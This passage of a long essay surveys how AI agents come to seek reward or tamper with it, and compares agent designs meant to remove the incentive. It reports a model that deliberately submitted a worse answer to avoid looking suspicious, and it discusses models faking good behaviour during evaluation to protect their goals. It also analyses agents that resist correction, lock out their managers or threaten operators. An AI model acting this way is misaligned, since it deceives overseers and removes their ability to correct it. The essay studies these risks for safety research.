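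Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic which suggest that o3 isn't the only model that thinks about graders. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Noticing a grader isn't the same as pursuing its approval, but the Fable 5 result is hard to explain if thoughts about the grader don't affect what the model does.

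### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner noticed that training on a broad range of tasks might help thoughts about reward to spread. If a model learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training reinforces skill at mazes only in mazes, but it could reinforce a thought such as "what earns a high score here?" in both. He didn't think this was conclusive, since training selects just as strongly for being good at mazes and sonnets.

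The essay *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a toy model. On each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about what earns reward or relies on a skill that it has learned for that task. Let p be the chance that it reasons about reward, s its average score when it does, and l its average score when it doesn't. Its overall average is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

If s is greater than l, training increases p. But training can only reinforce reasoning that the AI tries, so when p is small, the push towards that reasoning is roughly proportional to p × (s − l).

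Suppose the AI reasons about reward once in a thousand attempts, and scores 0.8 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. The push toward reasoning about reward is then only 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.0003. The AI practises its ordinary skill on the other 999 attempts. If that skill improves until it also scores 0.8, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking never becomes common.

Now suppose that training covers a hundred tasks, and that reasoning about reward carries over from each task to all the others while ordinary skills don't carry over. All hundred tasks reinforce that reasoning, giving it a total initial push of 0.03, so reward-seeking may spread before the ordinary skills catch up. If the AI had started by reasoning about reward only once in ten thousand attempts, it would take about a thousand tasks to give the same initial push. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in simulations,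 where enough variety in training can make up for a very low starting probability.

The conclusion depends heavily on what carries over. General skills that aren't reward-seeking, such as arithmetic and careful reading, also help with many tasks. Knowing what a grader rewards also doesn't tell an AI how to do it. A model that infers that its grader will run the tests still has to write code that passes, so its score when it reasons about reward depends partly on the same ordinary skills. The toy model treats that score and those skills as separate. If they improve together, reasoning about reward might add little except where the grader makes mistakes that the AI can exploit.

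Researchers have begun to measure these pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for calculating why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. One pressure worth measuring comes from having a fixed amount of computing power. If a company spreads the same number of attempts over ten times as many tasks, each specialised skill gets a tenth of the practice, while a strategy that works on every task gets as much as before.

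This is a problem for developers because varied training is also a standard remedy for models that learn the wrong goal. If a robot has learned to seek red objects, its trainers can add rooms where the rewarded object is blue. Such variety removes goals that only happened to match the reward in earlier training, but it can't remove the goal of getting the reward, because a model with that goal would do well on any task whose grading it understood.

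Other goals share this advantage with reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motives, in which a model pursues whatever causes training or its developers to keep its way of thinking. One such model might aim for high scores, while another might try to get its developers to choose it for release. All of them would do well in training, but they might behave quite differently once nobody was scoring them.

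### Behaving well to protect a goal

A model may also score well with its grader as a means to another goal. Suppose the factory agent has come to care about bending wire, and people evaluate it for ten days with a grader that rewards casting clips. If it bends wire during the evaluation, they will retrain it on day 11 and it will lose its goal. It can avoid this by casting clips for the ten days, after which they will leave it alone and it can bend wire from then on.

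Whether this is worthwhile depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, bending wire during the ten-day evaluation is worth 6.5 days' work to the agent, and all the days afterward are worth 3.5, so it bends wire and gets caught. With a factor of 0.99, the first ten days are worth 9.6 and the rest 90, so it casts clips until the evaluation ends. During the evaluation, it behaves exactly like an agent that has always been motivated to cast clips.

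Turner's thesis is therefore only partly reassuring. A model that cares about its task has no reason to fake its reward, but it may have a reason to stop people from changing what it cares about. His robot might want control of the button after all, so that nobody can use it to train the robot to stop caring about rubbish.

*Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason why training might weaken this kind of scheming. A schemer has to remember that it wants a high score only as a means to its real goal, and that it should abandon the score if a better way to reach that goal appears. If no better way ever appears in training, this extra reasoning does nothing useful and may fade, leaving a model that simply wants the score. That seems more likely if the reasoning takes up a fixed part of the network than if the model can work out the plan again whenever it needs it.

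The evidence on this is harder to interpret than the evidence on reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe an episode from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly hiding something from people who might check its work. It might have done so to keep a goal after training, or just to get a good result on that one task.

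A model's reasoning about training does not settle what motivates it either. Researchers at OpenAI use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario a model is in. They note that models may treat "training" and "evaluation" as roughly the same thing, or switch between them. A model that is unsure whether it is being trained can hardly have a settled plan to protect its goals from training. The contrastive test doesn't help, because its definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect something else.

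### More capable systems

Cohen assumed that an advanced agent would form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The late o3 checkpoint offers some support for this, since it had ideas about its grader and acted on them in ordinary programming tasks. But it is very different from the agent in his argument. The tests measured whether the model would do what its grader rewarded, and gave it no chance to take control of the grader or to prevent people from replacing it.

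They also didn't measure how far ahead the model looked. A model motivated only by its score on the present task may cheat whenever cheating is easy, but it has little reason to spend months gathering power. A model motivated by its scores over the following year may have a reason to do so. Both could show the same 78-point gap. The calculations about defending a reward signal depended mainly on how far ahead the agent looked and how much it would lose if people stopped it, and we don't yet have good measurements of either for a trained model.

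Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. An increase is plausible, but we can't estimate its speed from one training run, and the Olmo result shows that reward-seeking doesn't always appear. Safety training might reduce it, or might only teach a reward-seeker that its graders like honesty, which would improve its behaviour when it expects to be graded without changing its motivator.

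When nobody is grading it, a reward-seeker might still behave well by doing what a good grader would reward. It might just as well keep doing whatever looked good to its past graders, even where they were mistaken. The difference will matter most on tasks where people can't check the work. In a company that uses AI to improve AI, those tasks may include designing the next model and judging whether it is safe. A model motivated only by its grader's approval would have no reason of its own to ensure that a successor shared the developers' goals, as long as the successor passed the tests.

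The test may also stop working on more capable models, because it relies on a model accepting as fact what it learned from thousands of invented documents. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the test works partly because companies don't yet use such tests in training, and so models haven't learned to distrust what they read there. If developers rewarded models for showing a small gap, a reward-seeking model could learn to show one. Developers would therefore do better to keep the test out of training and run it on intermediate checkpoints, when a model may still be too unsophisticated to recognize it.

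## Choosing how the agent scores the future

Tests like the one on o3 measure a model's goals after training has shaped them. Designers who write an agent's motivator can act earlier, by building an agent that has no reason to subvert it. They could also put the scoring program out of reach, for example by encrypting it, but in their 2019 paper on reward tampering, published in *Synthese* in 2021, Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most such defences. An agent with no motive to tamper should leave its motivator alone however capable it becomes. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a clear design principle also saves people from guessing which agents are safe.

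### Judging the future by today's rule

An ordinary reward-maximising agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and whatever reward function is in place at each moment computes the reward for that moment. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead judges simulated futures by the function it has when it makes the choice. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Let S₂, S₃ and so on be the states of the world after the agent's first action, and let R(S, Θ) be the reward that function Θ gives to state S. The ordinary agent maximises

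R(S₂, Θ₂) + R(S₃, Θ₃) + …

while the redesigned agent maximises

R(S₂, Θ₁) + R(S₃, Θ₁) + …

To find out what this achieves, the paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. For the ordinary agent, two paths lead from an action to the next reward:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to use the first path, and tampering uses the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. Even then it may have no reason to, because the reward function might already give every outcome the maximum reward.

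Scoring all future states by Θ₁ removes the tampering path, since no action can change a function that was in place before the action. But a longer path remains:

- action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward

If the function changes, the agent's later self will choose different actions, and Θ₁ may give the results a low score. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its function. The theorem on realistic agents covers this kind of agent, the current-utility agent. Designers can remove this indirect incentive too, by making the agent plan as though it will always use Θ₁ to choose its later actions. The result is in effect the ignorant agent of the earlier paper, but here its failure to foresee changes to itself is useful.

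Everitt and colleagues compare these agents in their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the square where its user stands, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent itself can flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
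|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its current function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and the two squares | Rocks |
| Judges by its current function and ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor flips the rewards | Diamonds |

The third agent does what the designers want, though partly by luck. It has no motive to avoid or seek correction, so it might never have met the user if the user had stood in a far corner.

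These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to show that it will cooperate. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give the example of an agent that rewrites its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. The results further assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent that foresees changes might alter its function just to learn from the user's reaction.

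### The price of a stable goal

The second agent in the table leaves its motivator alone and spends its time collecting rocks. The same reasoning that keeps it from subverting its own rule also makes it resist correction, which is the main drawback of current-utility scoring. Suppose a mistake in the factory agent's rule makes it count scraps of bent wire as clips. The agent makes one scrap a day and has 100 days, and the managers plan to correct the rule after day 20. If it lets them, it makes 20 scraps. If it spends d days locking them out, it makes 100 − d. It therefore gains from any defence that takes fewer than 80 days, if it expects the defence to work.

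Everitt and colleagues list two further drawbacks in their paper on self-modification. If the designers planned for the agent's utility function to change as it learned more about what people want, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring. Designers often make an agent try random actions occasionally so it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Suppose the factory agent has to spend two days in every hundred on random experiments. If it expects them to yield nothing, it can gain two clips by deleting the routine. Its expectation may be wrong, but without the experiments it might never find out.

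*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this literature that an agent treats the process that sets its goal, including the people who enforce it, as something to shape. That fairly describes the ordinary reward-maximiser and the agent that foresees changes, but not the agent that ignores them. The agent that ignores changes won't protect its rule from its managers, but it won't protect it from a software fault either. It may also undo its own work. For example, it might fill the goal area with rocks and then, after a correction, have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Designers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about accidents or about being unable to correct a mistake.

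### Scoring the world instead of the reading

Judging the future by the present rule does not protect the rule's inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. An ordinary agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. A rule that counts visible diamonds gives this the highest score, so an agent that judges the future by that rule has no reason to avoid it.

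One remedy is to reward the agent only for an exact sequence of moves, such as one step up, one step right, then stop. The agent would then gain nothing by faking the view, but designers who knew the right moves could program them directly.

*Model-based Utility Functions* offers a more practical remedy. The agent first uses its actions and observations to infer a model of the world, and then scores the world as the model describes it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He is content because of that belief, not because of anything he observes. Watching a film doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe.

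In one of his two worked examples, the agent can see a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its setting for three steps out of four and takes a random one on the fourth. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the setting, and it can replace its observations with fake ones. If it watches the real switch, it is right on three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone, because faking them would make it worse at predicting the real switch.

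This motive depends on an unpredictable world. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model could work out the switch's setting without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard also showed the result only for particular examples. Everitt and colleagues later reached a more general result, assuming the rule can correctly read the agent's beliefs.

That condition is hard to meet because designers have to describe a paperclip before they know what the agent's model will look like, and the description may match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing. The model may also change. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that a clip is finished and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a rule that still uses the first number will treat the clip as only 10 percent likely to be finished. An agent that foresees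 this may try to stop anyone from improving its model, unless it can update the rule to match. An agent with this design may therefore resist correction of its beliefs as well as its goals.

### Learning what to value

Designers may not be able to write down the right rule. Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner, an agent that starts with a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities as evidence comes in.

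Such an agent has to judge an action partly by what it will have learned afterwards. *value learners and wireheading* makes this point with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. To see why, suppose the factory agent thinks it equally likely that the owners want large clips or small ones, and can find out by spending one of its 100 days reading the order book. If it scores the future using its present beliefs, every clip is worth half a point whatever its size, so reading loses half a point and gains nothing. If it scores each outcome using the beliefs it will have at the time, guessing is worth 50 points on average and reading first is worth 99.

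A value learner's utility function can change, like that of the future-utility agent that installs an easy rule, but only in response to evidence. The learner's formula specifies in advance how each observation should shift the probabilities, and an edit to its memory isn't evidence about what the owners want.

A value learner may still arrange the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examined agents that steer the process by which they learn values. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple case. A chess agent uses its reward as evidence about what its owners want. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that they want it to avoid losing and a one-third chance that they want it to lose. It can reach a neutral position or lose the game:

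| | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|
| Owners want it not to lose (probability 2/3) | 0 | −1 |
| Owners want it to lose (probability 1/3) | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also jam its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. If it then loses on purpose, it receives a reward of 1. Only the second possibility gives a lost game a score of 1, so the agent becomes certain that its owners wanted it to lose and values the result at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent cheats. Everitt and Hutter proved that this kind of learner always values an action at exactly the reward it expects to receive, so without a further restriction it is no better than an ordinary reward-maximiser.

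### A constraint without a list of forbidden acts

Their restriction compares two predictions about any state the agent might bring about. Prediction B is the agent's estimate of the reward it will receive there. Prediction C is its estimate of the reward it should receive there, given what it believes about the owners' wishes. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, each possible reward has the same probability under B as under C.

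With an unjammed sensor, B and C both give a lost game a two-thirds chance of a reward of −1 and a one-third chance of a reward of 1. With a jammed sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C still gives it only one-third, so the constraint rules out jamming.

The designers don't have to list forbidden acts, because the test doesn't refer to sensors, wires or limb movements. Any trick that makes the reward predictably higher than the agent thinks it should be for the state will separate B from C, even if no designer has thought of that trick. The designers also don't have to search the agent's internals for a belief that it has tampered with something, because they only need to be able to ask it for two probabilities.

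The constraint removes the motive to tamper as follows:

1. Suppose the agent reaches state s and receives reward r. By Bayes' rule, its probability for a utility function u changes from C(u) to C(u) × C(r given s and u) / C(r given s).
2. To find out what it expects to believe after an action, the agent averages this over the possible rewards, weighting each by B(r given s).
3. If B and C are equal, that weight cancels the bottom of the fraction. The remaining terms add up to C(u), the probability it started with.
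4. No permitted action can therefore shift the agent's beliefs in a direction that it can predict. It has to choose between actions by their effects on the world, scored by what it now believes.

In the chess example, losing is now worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your mind about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should.

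They also ran a small experiment with five situations and four kinds of sensor: honest, reversed, stuck at the worst reward and stuck at the best. The reward-maximising agent always chose a sensor stuck at the best reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent's only permitted choices had honest sensors.

The constraint has gaps. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the deserved reward is 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter rely on the agent having no reason to jam the sensor, which is plausible but doesn't rule out accidents. A bigger gap is that if the pool of utility functions includes "the owners want a high reading on the sensor", no reward can be evidence against it. Cohen's thought experiment with the magic box has the same problem. Designers have to leave such functions out or give them very low probabilities. The proof also covers only one action and one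 reward, and it requires the predictions B and C to match whenever the sensors work properly. In their experiment, Everitt and Hutter extracted a matching pair from two situations where they knew the sensors worked properly, but they left open how to do this for a large system.

### When the evidence comes from people

The chess agent's owners want the same thing whatever the agent does. Real people change their minds, so an agent could raise its score without tampering with its sensors, by making its owners easier to please. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) found that two remedies conflict. If the agent scores the future by what people will want then, it gains by changing what they want. If it scores everything by what people want at one fixed date, it has a reason to delete the part of its program that moves the date forward.

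Hibbard's solution compares how people would rate the same events before and after an action. Suppose the managers would have rated a week's output 6 out of 10, but after a month of the factory agent's flattery they would give the same week a 9. Their standards have dropped, so the agent must give the flattery a value of 0. However, the formula doesn't identify why the ratings changed. If the managers became more generous because they had come back from holiday, whatever the agent did beforehand would look like manipulation. The agent learns from past cases to avoid manipulative actions, and Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that it would recognise new ones. He thought safety might have to rest on statistical confidence instead.

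Everitt and colleagues describe another way to limit manipulation. The agent works out which reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a simple, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues that function. It gains nothing by flattering anyone, because flattery isn't part of the harmless policy. But it may ignore a real correction that its users would not have made in the imagined case. Agents that learn their goals may also go too far to get information, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that interrogates its user by force.

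### The factory under each design

The three versions of the factory agent show which flaws each design repairs. The third version's flaw is that it may confuse a clip with a report of a clip.

| Design | Seeks readings | Judges by its later rule | Scores clips by its current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-utility scoring | Still tampers with the counter | Stops installing easier rules | No change: it already resists correction |
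| Scoring a learned model of the world | Loses interest in the counter | May still install an easier rule | Can tell clips from reports, if the rule reads its beliefs correctly |
| Value learning alone | Tampers to make the evidence favourable | Only evidence can change its rule | Can learn that its rule is wrong, but may steer what it learns |
| Value learning with Everitt and Hutter's constraint | Has no motive to jam the counter | As above, though the proof doesn't cover rewriting the constraint | Can learn that its rule is wrong, with no motive to jam the sensors |
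| Hibbard's self-modelling agent | Scores what people value, so the counter matters less | Might learn that rewriting its own calculation raises its score | Accepts people's changing values, if it didn't cause the change |

No single row closes every route, but designers can combine rows. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that scores its model of the world, judges outcomes by its current function and ignores future changes to that function. They also suggest an agent that learns its goal from people but doesn't resist changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can freeze the goal and then correct it by hand.

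### A sound goal and the drive to improve

An agent that subverts its motivator is useless, but it may be less likely to keep growing. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside agents that only maximise reward, because they may hijack their own reward functions and never become superintelligent. It focuses on agents whose utility functions assign value to states of the world, the kind Dewey and Hibbard were trying to design.

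Repairing how the factory agent scores the future can restore its motive for self-improvement. If the agent judges by the rule it will have later, it can install an easy rule on the first day and never upgrade anything. With current-utility scoring and a rule about clips, it has the same reason as the 100-day agent to carry out seven or eight upgrades. Writing the goal as a separate rule also weakens the distrust of successors that Salib describes, because the agent can copy the rule into them.

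Hibbard's designs give an agent further reasons to improve itself. An agent that scores its model of the world benefits from a more accurate model, so it may have reason to improve its sensors as well as protect them. Hibbard devised self-modelling partly so that an agent could judge upgrades to itself. An agent with limited computing power can't calculate what it would do with more, but it can learn from its own record how its results improve with its resources. Chess programs show that such improvement can be predictable, since their ratings rise fairly predictably with the number of moves they look ahead.

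Learning from people could work against unlimited self-improvement. If the owners don't want an ever more powerful factory, a value learner can find that out and stop. An agent that ignores possible changes to its rule when it scores the future will let the owners stop it. Both safeguards depend on the owners noticing the growth in time, and on the agent's pool of candidate goals including some that count unwanted growth as bad.

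### From designs to trained systems

Everitt and colleagues wrote that an important next step is to turn their principles into practical, scalable algorithms. Some existing algorithms may already partly do this. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best choice at every later step. This resembles planning as though the present rule will always apply, so a Q-learning agent may naturally ignore changes to itself. SARSA, a related method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so agents using some variants may anticipate changes and resist them. Developers who choose between the two methods for speed or convenience may therefore also affect how the agent responds to correction.

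Large language models are further from these designs. Current-utility scoring needs a rule that the agent can apply to imagined futures, and Hibbard's method needs a model of the world in which designers can find the paperclips. A trained language model has neither as a separate part, and it may not have acquired the intended goal. The closest widely used equivalent to value learning is a reward model, which learns to imitate human judgements and then scores another model's answers. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models trained on these scores often learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and can get high scores for incoherent answers.

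The same paper adapts a set of small safety test worlds for language models, which read descriptions of their surroundings and act through text. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but did not improve the hidden measure and sometimes lowered it. The paper attributes this to using a capable model to optimise a stand-in for the real goal. Standard improvements to exploration and credit assignment are unlikely to fix the problem on their own, according to the paper. This gives some support for changing what the agent scores, but nobody has yet shown that these designs work in a model of that size.

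## Limiting how much the agent wants

An agent with a sound scoring rule can still have good reason to make itself more capable. The factory agent that scores real clips by its current rule does not tamper with its counter, but it still carries out seven or eight upgrades. Designers who want less self-improvement could give the agent less to gain from it, through a goal it can finish, a preference for ordinary plans, a short time horizon or no goal at all. They could also leave the motivator unprotected and hope that the agent subverts it and stops. All of these make the agent less useful, and it might escape some of the limits by rewriting itself or building a helper without them.

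### Goals that can be finished

Suppose the designers ask for 100 clips instead of as many as possible. The agent scores 1 if at least 100 clips exist after 100 days and 0 otherwise, so it maximises its chance of reaching the target. At one clip a day, it needs every day's production. If each day has a 1 percent chance of a breakdown that ruins that day's production, the agent succeeds only 37 percent of the time. If it first spends ten days on an upgrade that raises output by half, it needs only 67 of the remaining 90 days, and its chance of failure drops below one in a trillion. Most people would stop upgrading there, but the agent still gains slightly from any further reduction in risk, and the plan with the best chance of success has four rounds of upgrades.

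Finishing the clips may not stop the agent either, because it can keep checking them, like Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32. If it is 99 percent sure of its count, a recount that makes it 99.9 percent sure adds 0.009 to its expected score, and a second that makes it 99.99 percent sure adds 0.0009.

Designers could penalize the agent for effort. If each recount takes 0.001 off the score, the agent recounts once and stops, because a second recount would add less than the penalty subtracts. But the penalty applies only to actions the designers thought of. An agent penalized for recounts might instead build a better sensor, or a helper whose recounts aren't penalized.

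A satisficer avoids the endless checking because it accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that values every clip equally and has a threshold of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten clips, its expected score is 9, so it stops making and counting them. However, the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the satisficer chooses. Building a maximiser that will make a million clips is also acceptable, and so is becoming one. If the satisficer builds a maximiser as a helper, the helper may keep making clips long after the satisficer has reached its threshold.

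The agent could instead aim for an expected total of exactly 100 clips. It would then have no use for a helper that makes a million, because that would overshoot. But it would accept a gamble with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million clips and otherwise none, since the expected total is also 100.

A finite target suits a job with a clear end, such as filling an order, where it makes the agent only slightly less useful. It suits open-ended work such as research much less well, because nobody knows in advance how much is enough.

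### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a more careful way of settling for less than the maximum expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent.

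Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely monthly plans that human managers might choose for the factory. Of these, 900 make 100 clips each and 99 make 130 each. The last plan makes 5,000 clips by stripping wire from the town's power lines, which the scoring rule does not penalise.

| Agent | Picks from | Chance of stripping the power lines | Average clips otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
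| Imitates the managers | All 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 103 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | Best 100 | 1% | 130 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | Best 10 | 10% | 130 |
| Maximiser | Best 1 | 100% | – |

The top-10-percent quantilizer makes about a quarter more clips than the managers and is ten times as likely to strip the power lines. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q takes any action at most 1/q times as often as that action occurs in the trusted distribution. If the managers' plans cause an average of $10 of unnoticed damage a month, this quantilizer's plans cause an average of at most $100. Taylor showed that no other way of choosing gets a higher expected utility under the same limit on damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected the apple taken.

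The bound holds only if there is a limit to the benefits the scoring rule overlooks, though the harms it overlooks can be of any size. Carey (2019) examined this condition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose half the managers' plans have an overlooked benefit of $1,000 and the other half an overlooked harm of $1,000. The average is zero, so ten times the average is also zero, yet every plan in the top tenth could be a harmful one. Carey proved that if overlooked benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

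Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score didn't match what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards, so an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring runs by human players, did better than the ordinary learner in all three games. A quantilizer that used the top 1 percent also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game where the guarantee applied. These quantilizers only approximated the ones in the theory, because they had only a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly.

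Repeated choices weaken the protection. If the factory's quantilizer picks a new plan every month and the rare plan stays available, its chance of stripping the power lines within 100 months is 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the managers. The quantilizer can make each unlikely step up to ten times as likely, so a harmful scheme that needs three such steps in a row can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing one long plan at the start limits the total increase to a factor of ten, but then the agent can adapt only in ways that the plan provides for.

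Whether a quantilizer improves itself depends on its trusted distribution. If managers would rewrite the factory's planning software in one of every 10,000 plans, a top-10-percent quantilizer would do so in at most one of every 1,000. The same bound applies to building a helper that maximises. MIRI sees this as an advantage over the satisficer, because maximising is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. The protection disappears if the trusted people are AI researchers, whose job is to build more capable systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, so choosing at random from good plans shouldn't by itself count as a defence against seeking power.

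A trusted distribution is also hard to obtain. Developers of language models already use a related method when they penalise a model in training for moving too far from a base model that predicts human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that this penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent if the base model has merely learned to predict a trusted person. A good predictor is uncertain about what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it must assign some probability to actions the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues found some evidence of the problem when they trained a language model, though present systems are too weak to show it fully. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", but this alternative is so far only theoretical.

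Google DeepMind's safety team objected in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that optimising less strongly weakens all of an agent's planning, including the planning people want. The team didn't expect the protection to justify the lost performance, and was more favourable to limiting how far ahead the agent plans.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

With a discount factor of 0.9, the factory agent never upgrades, because the benefits arrive too late to count for much. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a stricter version of this limit in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It operates in episodes and tries to maximise reward only within the current one. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

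BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator is outside, the agent has received all the reward it tries to maximize. Taking over the factory, or the world, would gain it nothing, even if it knew exactly how to do so. BoMAI is therefore an exception to the claim that almost any goal makes power useful.

The argument could fail if the agent misunderstood where its reward comes from. Two models of the world might fit everything BoMAI has observed:

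- Its reward is the number that the operator enters during the episode.
- Its reward is the number that the computer's memory holds some time after the door opens, which events outside could change.

An agent would care about the outside world if it believed the second model. BoMAI therefore penalises models for the amount of memory they need, and acts on the most probable one. The second model should need more memory, because it has to track events outside as well as inside.

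Cohen and his co-authors proved two results about how BoMAI behaves as the number of episodes grows. First, it earns reward at least as well as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes so that BoMAI can learn. Those episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn. Second, if the penalty on memory is severe enough, BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models where outside events don't affect its reward, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like.

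The second result assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. The only evidence offered is loosely related. Among programs that did better than average on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also does not cover the early episodes. Only an informal argument suggests that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough to make plans about the outside world. Nobody could run BoMAI, because its calculations are far beyond any real computer.

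Suppose the operator asks for a production plan for the factory. BoMAI's reward depends on whether the plan convinces the operator, so a persuasive bad plan gets the same reward as a sound one. The operator could test the plan outside, find a fault, and start the next episode better informed. A team could also ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. Slow progress like this is tolerable if a failed plan does only limited damage.

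Blackmail is a more serious worry. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it has no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. The paper argues that the damage would have to come through the operator, who could prevent it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator recognizes the threat and has the discipline to do nothing, but a plan with hidden effects might not look like a threat.

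BoMAI's limit on ambition should last better than a satisficer's threshold, because a helper in the outside world can't do anything for BoMAI before the episode ends. BoMAI could still have reason to think faster within an episode. The bigger drawback is that BoMAI is less useful. It can't run the factory, and it learns from what happens after an episode only through what a later operator tells it.

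### Approval in place of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to make short horizons practical for ordinary machine learning. An agent that maximises only its next reward is short-sighted, but many useful actions pay off later. Their remedy is to have an overseer predict how useful each action will be and include the prediction in the reward. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of all its rewards, but an agent trained with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) learns to maximise only

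r₁ + a₁

where r₁ is the reward for the present action and a₁ is the overseer's approval of it. The overseer must judge the action before seeing its results.

The factory agent might propose maintenance on Monday that leaves the counter unguarded, so that it can tamper with the counter on Tuesday. Ordinary training would reward the maintenance for Tuesday's false readings, making the agent more likely to propose it again. Under MONA, the reward for the maintenance depends only on what the overseer thinks of it on Monday. If it looks pointless, the agent has no reason to learn it, even if the overseer never suspects the plan.

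Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards each time.

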